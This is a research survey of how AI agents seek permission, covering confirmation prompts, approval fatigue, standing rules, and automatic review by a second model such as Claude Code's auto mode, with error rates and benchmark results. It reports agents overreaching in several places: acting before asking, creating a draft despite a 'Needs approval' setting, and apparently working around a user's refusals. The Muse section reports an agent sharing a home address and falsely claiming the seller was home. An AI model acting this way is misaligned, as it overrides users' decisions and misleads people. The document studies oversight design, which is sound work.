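Yin and colleagues returned to human operators in a 2026 experiment comparing two kinds of writing suggestion. Fifteen writers each outlined two stories in 45-minute sessions, while 15 other participants selected or edited suggestions from a language model. In one session, each suggestion was a next sentence that the writer could add to the story with a click. In the other, the writer received exploratory proposals, such as a question about where the plot might go, and couldn't insert them directly.

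The researchers call the completed sentences "intrusive" and the proposals "non-intrusive". The writers felt more autonomy and ownership with the proposals, but also more mental demand and time pressure. Similarly, a message about the flight that lists three options and asks what the user would like gives them more say than one that recommends the 20:45, but it is harder to deal with during a meeting.

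Writers worked about 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as they did on average over the session. Yin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the suggestions helped writers get unstuck. But the operators often chose moments when the writer had stalled, and some of those writers would have sped up again without help. Suggestions also tended to arrive late, after the writer had moved on to the next sentence. One writer said the delay made it too late to revise the plot. The suggestions stayed in a side panel, which kept them out of the way but also made it easier to read them when they were out of date.

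### Unsolicited help as a threat

Some drawbacks of unrequested help are unrelated to its timing. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, argue that unrequested help can suggest to people that they aren't competent or independent. They tested this by asking full-time workers in the United States to imagine themselves in short written scenes (vignettes) and rate statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence."

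In the first experiment, 761 participants imagined preparing a client presentation and getting help, which they either had or hadn't asked for, from a colleague or ChatGPT. When they had asked for help, the average threat rating was 1.83 for the colleague and 2.37 for ChatGPT. When they hadn't, the average rose to 2.83 for the colleague and 2.70 for ChatGPT. The increase was much smaller for ChatGPT, partly because people already found its requested help more threatening than a colleague's.

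The second experiment, with 571 participants, compared three ways in which an assistant built into PowerPoint might help.

| How the help came about | Threat | Willingness to accept the help |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| The assistant offered and waited for an answer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| The assistant went ahead and produced a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than help the user had asked for, whether the system offered it first or acted without asking. The small difference between offering and acting was not statistically significant. Harari and Amir conclude that a confirmation step may not be enough to make unsolicited help welcome.

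Vignettes are good at isolating a single feature. Everyone reads the same scene, software failures can't affect the results, and the researchers can change who started the exchange while keeping most other details constant. With several hundred people, they can also detect small effects like the ones found here. In the second experiment, the type of help accounted for about 2% of the variation in threat.

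Participants reported what they thought they would do, so the scenes can't show what people do when they are busy and a message appears. They also can't show whether the sense of threat fades after a week of useful suggestions. Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, but the researchers varied the type of help and not the threat itself, so the threat may not have caused the reluctance.

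The comparison between offering and acting also has two limitations. The assistant that offered help asked the user to upload data first, while the one that acted had already used the data and attached a finished draft, so some people may have preferred the draft simply because it took less effort. The assistant that acted also only prepared something for the user to look at, and didn't send the presentation to the client.

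The experiments therefore don't rule out that people would mind an unrequested purchase more than an offer to buy. They measured a threat to people's sense of competence, whereas the guitar player objected to losing a decision about his own room. An offer to improve somebody's presentation may imply that it needs improving. People may find it less threatening to be offered a replacement for a flight the airline cancelled, since that implies nothing about them, but Harari and Amir didn't test such a case.

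## Confirmation at each step

Unlike a veto window, a request for confirmation protects users even if they never see it, because the assistant doesn't book without a yes.

### The case for asking every time

A system that requests confirmation before each step doesn't have to infer what a general instruction covers. Each confirmation authorises one action with a known price and time. The user can also add facts the system lacks, such as the strike warning on the radio, when they matter.

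Asking the user to confirm each step also catches mistakes before later steps build on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished result. The students who used OpenClaw had a similar preference for their email.

All of this depends on four assumptions:

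- the user reads the request;
- the user understands what the action will do;
- the user is free to refuse;
- the request comes before the effect.

The simulated user in AuthorizationBench met the first three assumptions perfectly, but a real user may not. If an assumption fails, the action still runs when the user says yes, and the record shows that the user approved it. The user is then no better protected than if the system hadn't asked, and gets more of the blame.

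### Habituation

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. In another scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity also declined, though less sharply, for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

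Lower brain activity doesn't have to mean worse decisions. Drivers, for example, recognise a familiar stop sign quickly and still stop. Learning what happens to decisions required watching people respond to warnings over a longer period, which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues did in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

Researchers first scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

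In a second experiment, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, the app store showed what the app would have permission to do. The researchers told the students not to install any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

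The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can stop heeding requests even when they are infrequent. Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, and those who refused an app had to find another, because they had to install three each day. But the researchers assigned the two designs at random, and the designs differed only in appearance, so the gap between 55% and 76% is good evidence that attention played a part.

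### The 97% approval rate

Programming agents ask for confirmation far more often than an app store does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93% from the company.

Anthropic published the new figure in August 2026 to justify changing Claude Code's default on most paid plans for individuals and teams. Claude Code would now have a second model check each action instead of asking users to approve it. The company therefore had a reason to look for weaknesses in manual approval.

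A user who approves almost every request may still be paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them should be refused. A user who judges every request correctly will approve 97% of them, and so will a user who reads none and refuses 30 at random. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests each one refused.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that the same people do push back on some requests, although they may often reject a plan to ask for changes. Plans also appear less often than permission prompts, concern matters on which users probably have an opinion, and come before the agent has done much work.

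The other evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The second model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers stopped only six commands that the model had let through, out of 116, so a human check after the automatic one would have added very little in this experiment.

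About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the beginning. Still, research on habituation would predict a drop in refusals.

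The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The result shows that people can miss nearly all dangerous requests in a long series of mostly harmless ones, but not that Claude Code's actual users miss 86% of them.

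Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. But a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may also have differed in their projects and habits.

### What practitioners say they do

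Salerno and colleagues give a view from outside the company. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

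These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the last one is probably too low. The participants were volunteers, some recruited from online communities about AI agents, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most people.

The interviews show how users come to read approval requests less carefully. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another called careful approval exhausting. A third complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

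Approving requests without reading them can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a request properly takes ten seconds and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The user would then spend almost three hours reading for each danger caught, and few employers would value that. A user who stops reading saves those hours, and usually nothing goes wrong.

However, 76.6% of people in the survey said they take more care checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is true, approval fatigue affects routine requests most. A dangerous command that looks routine is still hard to notice.

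Salerno and colleagues also conclude that a system that learns from its users' decisions should not treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the same action approved automatically in future. The user may have approved it because they were tired or facing a deadline.

### Turning the questions off

Some users turn off confirmation requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

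For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of programming agents misusing access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent was running with automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the individual action. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. (Some reports fall into both groups.) Most of these cases therefore involved a missing confirmation rather than a misread one. Zhong and colleagues attribute the missing confirmations largely to excessive prompting, since users without automatic approval can face hundreds of prompts in a session.

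An agent's mistake can be permanent. In public reports of agents damaging files, users could not fully recover their data in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. Zhong and colleagues found a failure by the model in 168 reports and by the software around it in 218, so the reports don't suggest that users were mainly to blame. The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely write about uneventful sessions.

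### Understanding the request

A programming agent usually shows the command it wants to run, but a user who reads every word of it may still not know what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In another example, a developer approves an ordinary command to build a project, and a malicious component inside the project reads the developer's private login key.

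Research found that phone users understood permission requests poorly even when the requests were in plain language. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users in 2011 and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. When asked what three permissions allowed an app to do, 3% of the survey respondents got all three right.

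That test was strict, as one question required people to know that an app with permission to read a calendar couldn't also edit it. In the laboratory, 24% showed a competent, if imperfect, understanding, and 20% could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues therefore called the system neither a total success nor a complete failure. Android also showed its list once, before the app had done anything, while an agent can ask about a particular action and explain why it would take it.

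The effects of booking a flight are easier to describe, but a request can still omit important ones. "Book the 20:45 for €210?" leaves out that the fare is non-refundable and that the plane lands after the last train into town. If either fact would have changed the user's answer, the user has not approved the purchase the assistant makes.

### Being free to refuse

Users can always click no, but refusing may make it harder to finish their work. One practitioner in the interviews described having three hours to deliver some work and not reading anything. The programming agent Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox, which restricts the files they can reach. When a command fails there, Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox. A user who says no keeps the protection, but may have to do the work some other way.

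A refusal may also achieve less than the user intended. One practitioner turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals. The agent may not have broken any rule. Agents look for another route when something blocks them, and users often want them to. But he couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals.

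Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who answers "No" to the 20:45 flight could dislike that flight or no longer want to travel. The assistant may suggest the 21:30 if it assumes the first, and will stop looking if it assumes the second. A third button, "Stop looking for flights", would let the user show which they mean.

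### Asking before the effect

A confirmation request protects the user only if it comes before the action takes effect. In AuthorizationBench, most of the overreaching agents that asked for confirmation did so after their first forbidden action.

An agent that asks before acting can still ask too late to prevent some effects. If it asks whether to send a confidential document to a colleague, it has already read the document. Its earlier steps may also have narrowed the user's choice. If an assistant cancels the user's hotel and then asks about the flight, the user can no longer choose freely between travelling and staying at home.

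The action the system takes must also be the one the user approved. If the user approves a €210 ticket and the fare has risen to €340 by the time the assistant pays, the approval doesn't cover the purchase. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action and then seen the agent do something different from what they expected.

### What an unread yes does to the calculation

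In Horvitz's rule, asking is the cautious option between doing nothing and acting, but only if the user reads the question. The non-refundable fare is the clearest example of what happens when the user says yes without reading the question. The example uses the same invented utilities as before and assumes the user is free to answer.

Suppose the user taps yes without reading half the time. If they want the booking, this does no harm, and asking is still worth 85. If they don't want it, half the time they read the question and refuse, which is worth 80 as before, and the other half they buy an unwanted ticket, which is worth −300. Asking is then worth −110 on average when they don't want the booking.

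Compared with staying silent, the harm of asking a user who doesn't want the ticket is now 100 − (−110) = 210. The benefit of asking one who does is still 85 − 40 = 45, so the lower threshold is 210 ÷ (210 + 45), or 0.82. Compared with asking, the harm of an unwanted booking is −110 − (−300) = 190 and the benefit of a wanted one is 15, so the upper threshold is 190 ÷ 205, or 0.93. Asking is better than both staying silent and booking without asking only when *p*, the probability that the user wants the booking, is between 0.82 and 0.93, compared with 0.31 to 0.96 for a careful reader.

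| Share of requests the user approves unread | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 and 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.56 and 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.72 and 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.82 and 0.93 |
| 75% | Never |

Most of the change is at the lower end of the assistant's confidence. When the assistant is only 60% sure that the user wants the ticket, asking a careful reader is worth 83, staying silent is worth 64, and asking a user who reads half the time is worth 7. Asking the second user is risky because there is a good chance that they will say yes without reading the question.

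If the user approves more than about 74% of requests unread, asking is never the best of the three options. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. People would presumably look harder at a €210 charge than at one more command in a test project, but asking can be the best option only if they do.

Despite what the table might suggest, the assistant still needs permission to buy when its user is careless. It could instead send a notification with no button to tap, saying that the airline has cancelled the flight and the 20:45 has seats. The user would then have to open the offer and choose the flight, which is more work but much harder to do without noticing.

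### Fewer and better-placed confirmations

Most of the evidence against confirmation is about asking for it constantly. Designers can require confirmation only for the actions where it matters and let the system take other actions the user has authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it is making high-stakes changes to live systems.

The idea is older than current agents. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposed guidelines for choosing how each kind of phone permission should be granted. A preliminary evaluation suggested that the guidelines would reduce the number of warnings users see.

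For agents, the most useful criteria are whether the user can reverse the action and how much a mistake would harm them. These criteria would sort the assistant's steps on the afternoon of the cancelled flight roughly as follows.

| Step | If it turns out to be wrong | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare later flights | Nothing has changed | No |
| Draft a message to Lisbon | The user deletes the draft | No |
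| Buy a refundable ticket | The user cancels it, if they find out in time | Not if the user has already authorised such purchases |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | The user loses €210 | Yes |
| Send the message to a client | The client has read it | Yes |

The two criteria sometimes give different results. A message telling a close colleague "I'll be late" can't be unsent, but hardly anyone would want to approve it. Deleting 3,000 files may be fully reversible, but the user can still lose a day's work if they don't notice until the next morning.

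Zhong and colleagues built a version of this for files, called YoloFS. It keeps all of an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the agent can write and delete without asking. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places the user hasn't yet approved. If the user doesn't answer in time, it denies access.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed user input an average of 0.9 times per task on its own and 0.4 times with YoloFS, with about the same success rate. Codex, using its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. A program answered all the prompts, so the test shows that an agent can work with fewer prompts, but not that people read the remaining ones more carefully.

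YoloFS also moves part of the decision to a final review, where the user sees which files have actually changed. This is far more informative than seeing a command, but the user can still approve the changes without reading them, as with any other request. In 3 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent mistook the damage for a normal result and left it for the review. In one of these, a script had copied the project's source files and then deleted the originals. Nobody has tested whether a tired user would catch such damage.

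It may be better to ask for confirmation once, after the plan is made and before the first step that is hard to reverse. The assistant could ask, "Book the 20:45 for €210, non-refundable, and tell your client you'll land at 23:30?" This replaces two requests with one and shows the user how the steps fit together. The user should also be able to accept the flight and remove the message, since with an all-or-nothing question, refusing one means giving up the other.

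When requests are rare, designers can make them harder to skip. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested security dialogs that briefly blocked the risky choice and drew attention to the important information. After a run of repeated dialogs, people shown these versions were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision than people shown a standard one. Most people would tolerate such a delay on a payment, but not on 200 requests a day.

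Important requests should probably also look different from routine messages. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, suspect that people who have learned to dismiss ordinary notifications will dismiss a similar-looking warning the first time they see it. They proposed an experiment to test this, in which some warnings are answered with a slider instead of a click. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should state whether the user can undo the action, and how. That would help the user decide how to respond to the request as well as notice it.

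Asking less often is also risky, because somebody must decide in advance which actions are important. If the system wrongly classes a purchase as refundable, it won't ask the user to confirm. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter had judged a command by its wording and missed what the command would do.

Nor does a small number of requests guarantee that people read them, as the app-store experiment showed with fewer than five warnings a day.

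## Deciding in advance: standing rules and automatic review

Some designers therefore try to avoid asking the user for a decision each time the agent is about to act. The user can set standing rules beforehand or approve a whole plan at once, or a second model can review each action in the user's place.

| Design | Who decides | When | Knowing what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The user | Just before each action | The details of that action |
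| Standing rule | The user | Before any case comes up | The kind of action, but not the case |
| Plan approval | The user | Once per task, before the first step | The intended steps, but not what the agent will run into |
| Automatic review | A second model | Just before each action | The action and what the user has told the agent |

A standing rule might let the assistant buy any refundable replacement ticket under €250, so when the flight was cancelled it could book the 20:45 without interrupting the meeting. The user had time to think about the limit when writing the rule, but knew nothing about this trip then. An automatic reviewer would know about this purchase, but would have to infer from the user's messages whether the user had allowed it.

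### Rules with conditions

"Always" and "never" rules decide future cases in advance, while an "ask" rule leaves the decision until a case comes up. Adding conditions can make a rule fit better. In the earlier example, the user wants the ticket on 90 of every 100 similar afternoons, so an assistant that books every time buys ten unwanted tickets. Suppose the Lisbon meeting has a video link on eight of those ten afternoons and on five of the other 90. If the assistant asks when there is a video link and books otherwise, it asks 13 times and buys only two unwanted tickets without asking. But the user has to think of video links in advance, and a long list of conditions is hard to remember.

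It also matters who writes the rules, because a programming project can come with its own Claude Code settings file, which the user may not have written. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project file set to switch off the permission checks instead makes the session start with manual approval.

### Approving a whole plan

With plan approval, the user answers one question about the whole sequence, like the earlier request to book the 20:45 and tell the client. The user sees the actual prices and times, which no standing rule could have included.

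The agent may not be able to follow the plan, though. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of going as written, all five do so only 59% of the time. The rest of the time, a problem such as a sold-out flight or a changed fare forces the agent to depart from what the user approved. It can ask again, which brings back the interruptions, or decide for itself which changes are small enough to make without asking.

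The user can settle some of these cases by approving limits along with the plan, such as a price below €250, a landing before midnight and no messages to anyone else. These limits act as standing rules for one task. The software has to enforce them, because a user who approves a plan and goes back to a meeting won't notice an extra email.

### What researchers propose and companies sell

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes.

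Many of the 21 proposals try to reduce the user's work. Six let users write rules in ordinary language. Another five don't let users state rules, but predict suitable ones from the request or other context. Twelve don't rely on an AI model's judgment when enforcing rules, which makes the results more predictable. But none of the proposals fully combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

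Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. This is a serious gap because the main weakness of a standing rule is that circumstances change after the user sets it.

The commercial agents did better on changing permissions, but they tended either to ask the user constantly or to rely on automatic review that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give that approval in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and freely opened Gmail in that browser.

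Claude offered three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026.

A user who chose "Needs approval" had decided to be asked before Claude created a draft, even though a draft does little harm and asking for an email arguably authorises one. No setting would make Claude always ask, so the user's control over drafts was only nominal.

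In Claude Cowork, once a session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user couldn't withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026, so the details may have changed. They couldn't see the products' internal workings, and their comparison doesn't show how well people use such settings.

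### An experiment with 18 actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included adding $12 travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

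The participants used one of three designs:

- With step-by-step approval, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- With automatic review, 44 people decided only the ten actions that a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had not allowed by itself. The model had made its decisions before the study, and the ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- With standing rules, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

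| | Step-by-step approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Requests for overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every step (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Standing rules led to fewer requests than step-by-step approval but didn't reliably save time. In all three groups, nearly all the necessary actions went ahead.

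People left most decisions for later when they set their rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" in every category. As a result, most of the overreaching actions came back to them as requests, and they approved two thirds of these. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 by hand, and a rule had allowed the other 15.

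It's unclear why people with standing rules approved so much, because Yan didn't ask them for their reasons. Those who distrusted a category could choose "never" and stop seeing requests for it, so the people who still saw requests may have been more permissive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less overreach even when automatic refusals are counted. Writing rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks.

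Yan used "overreach" to mean actions outside the assigned tasks, but a person who sees "Add $12 travel insurance" and clicks "Allow" has authorised the purchase. Some participants may have wanted the insurance. All 31 people whose rules sent them the request to call the airport approved it. The result measures how often people refused extras, rather than how often the assistant acted without permission.

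Still, not all the approvals matched what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. Those with standing rules later received 56 requests for the kinds of actions to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or paid less attention.

The three groups' ratings of how much they felt in control didn't differ reliably, even though some people had weaker protection.

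The study has important limits. Participants didn't risk their own money or data, and a session took about 11 minutes, too short to show whether people improve their rules with experience. The designs differed in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing rules. Assignment was also only partly random, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the first round. Among the 94 people from that first round, the gap between standing rules and step-by-step approval was even larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

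### Preference and commitment

Yan explains the result by distinguishing preference from commitment. A user who chooses "ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case, while one who chooses "always" or "never" commits to an answer before knowing the case. Without that commitment, the user goes back to getting confirmation requests, with all their weaknesses.

Broad categories make it hard to commit to "always" or "never". "Send or publish information" covered a reply to a dinner invitation, a message to a roommate and a public post about being away from home. "Ask" was a sensible choice because "never" would have blocked the dinner reply and "always" would have published the post.

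But people often chose "ask" even where "never" would have lost them nothing. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it and 10 chose "never". If everyone had chosen "never" for that category and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, about as much as the automatic-review group. But the participants didn't know what requests were coming, and somebody who might need help with a bank statement has a reason not to choose "never".

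Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests an "ask" rule would produce, with an estimate of how many to expect. After several similar answers, the system could propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one colleague. Yan's design requires the user to confirm the new rule, which matters because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warned. But a tired user could also approve the new rule without reading it, and the mistake would then apply to every later case.

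A "never" rule also protects the user only if the software recognises the forbidden kind of action. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden type and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the uncertain cases to the user only reduced the misses to 11%, because most of the program's mistakes weren't among those cases. The participants' sessions used categories that Yan had checked by hand, so these errors didn't affect the experiment.

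### The keyboard sale

In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about the deal or the visit and wasn't available. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left.

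Accounts of what Robb had allowed differ in emphasis. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says he had entered his address as the pickup location but never permitted Muse to share it with buyers. In EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb attributes the episode to a standing setting for Marketplace messages. He had expected Muse to ask again before arranging a visit.

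Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Muse normally asks before it sends a message, but a standing permission would have let it send one without asking. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points out that Robb's screenshots can't establish why Muse gave out the address, and that finding out would take a log or an explanation from Meta.

### What a general permission covers

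In the keyboard sale, Muse used messages to say that the keyboard was available, accept a price, give an address, arrange a visit and claim that Robb was at home. If permissions are set by tool, permission to send messages covers all five acts, although their effects on the seller are very different. Most sellers would automate the answer to "Is this still available?" but would want to know when a stranger is coming to their door.

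A better test than which tool the system used is whether the act is necessary or incidental to what the user wants done, as in the law of agency. Negotiating is plausibly part of handling a sale, but accepting a low offer isn't if the seller has a minimum price in mind. The keyboard was for pickup, so the buyer needed an address at some point, and Robb had entered one for that purpose. Sharing it once a deal was firm is arguably defensible. Agreeing to a time without checking that the seller would be there is much harder to defend, because the sale couldn't succeed without the seller there. Telling the buyer that Robb was present was false, and permission to reply to messages doesn't plausibly include permission to make things up.

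People could reasonably disagree about whether a general permission covers some actions, which is a reason for the product to specify this in advance. When a user grants such a permission, the product could list what it includes and what still needs separate approval. For Marketplace messages, accepting a price, giving an address and agreeing to meet could each have its own setting. Users would still have far fewer decisions to make than if the product asked before every message.

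Robb wrote a narrower rule himself after the event. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes his instruction to Muse: "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." People tend to write rules about the last thing that went wrong, and Robb's would have prevented the visit but doesn't cover low offers or what to do if somebody only asks for the address.

A second check doesn't necessarily help if it uses the same broad permission. Meta's Sentinel tool monitors everything leaving the virtual machine, an isolated cloud computer, on which Muse runs. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises whatever is going out. If the permission to answer Marketplace messages counts as such a policy, a message containing the address could pass. An automatic reviewer has to determine whether the user's permission covers this particular message, which is harder.

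### How Claude Code's automatic review works

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how Claude Code's automatic review, called "auto mode", tries to answer that question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own standing rules allow, except that auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any command.
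2. Edits to files inside the current project also run without review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes.
3. The reviewing model checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The review has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding. This second stage lets through many harmless actions that the first would have blocked.

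The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the results because a web page or file might contain malicious instructions. Without them, the reviewer may lack facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123 on a shared computer, the reviewer can't see where the agent found that ID or whose job it is.

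Its instructions treat actions the user asked for as authorised and actions the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, unless the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to decide.

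### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%.

A second test used 52 overeager actions from real sessions, in which the agent had gone further than the user allowed. An employee had refused each action, or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the usual margin of error puts the miss rate between roughly 9% and 30%, and Anthropic selected the cases rather than drawing them at random. The reviewer missed fewer, 5.7%, of 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

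At these rates, if ten of 1,000 actions were overeager, the reviewer would block about eight of them and miss two. It would also block about four harmless actions, but each of these blocks would be a minor setback because the agent can usually find another way.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it read too much into the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Keyboard sellers and their agents can disagree about the scope of a permission in the same way.

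Anthropic considers the system a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. Few people seem to keep up such careful review for long, judging by the company's own comparison of human and automatic review.

### A test with ambiguous requests

An independent test gave a far less favourable result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 routine computer maintenance requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request involved targets the user had authorised alongside similar ones the agent had to leave alone. The requests ranged from naming the exact target to hinting vaguely that some old job "could use attention".

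Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on the requests with auto mode switched on. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected something the user had not authorised it to change. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

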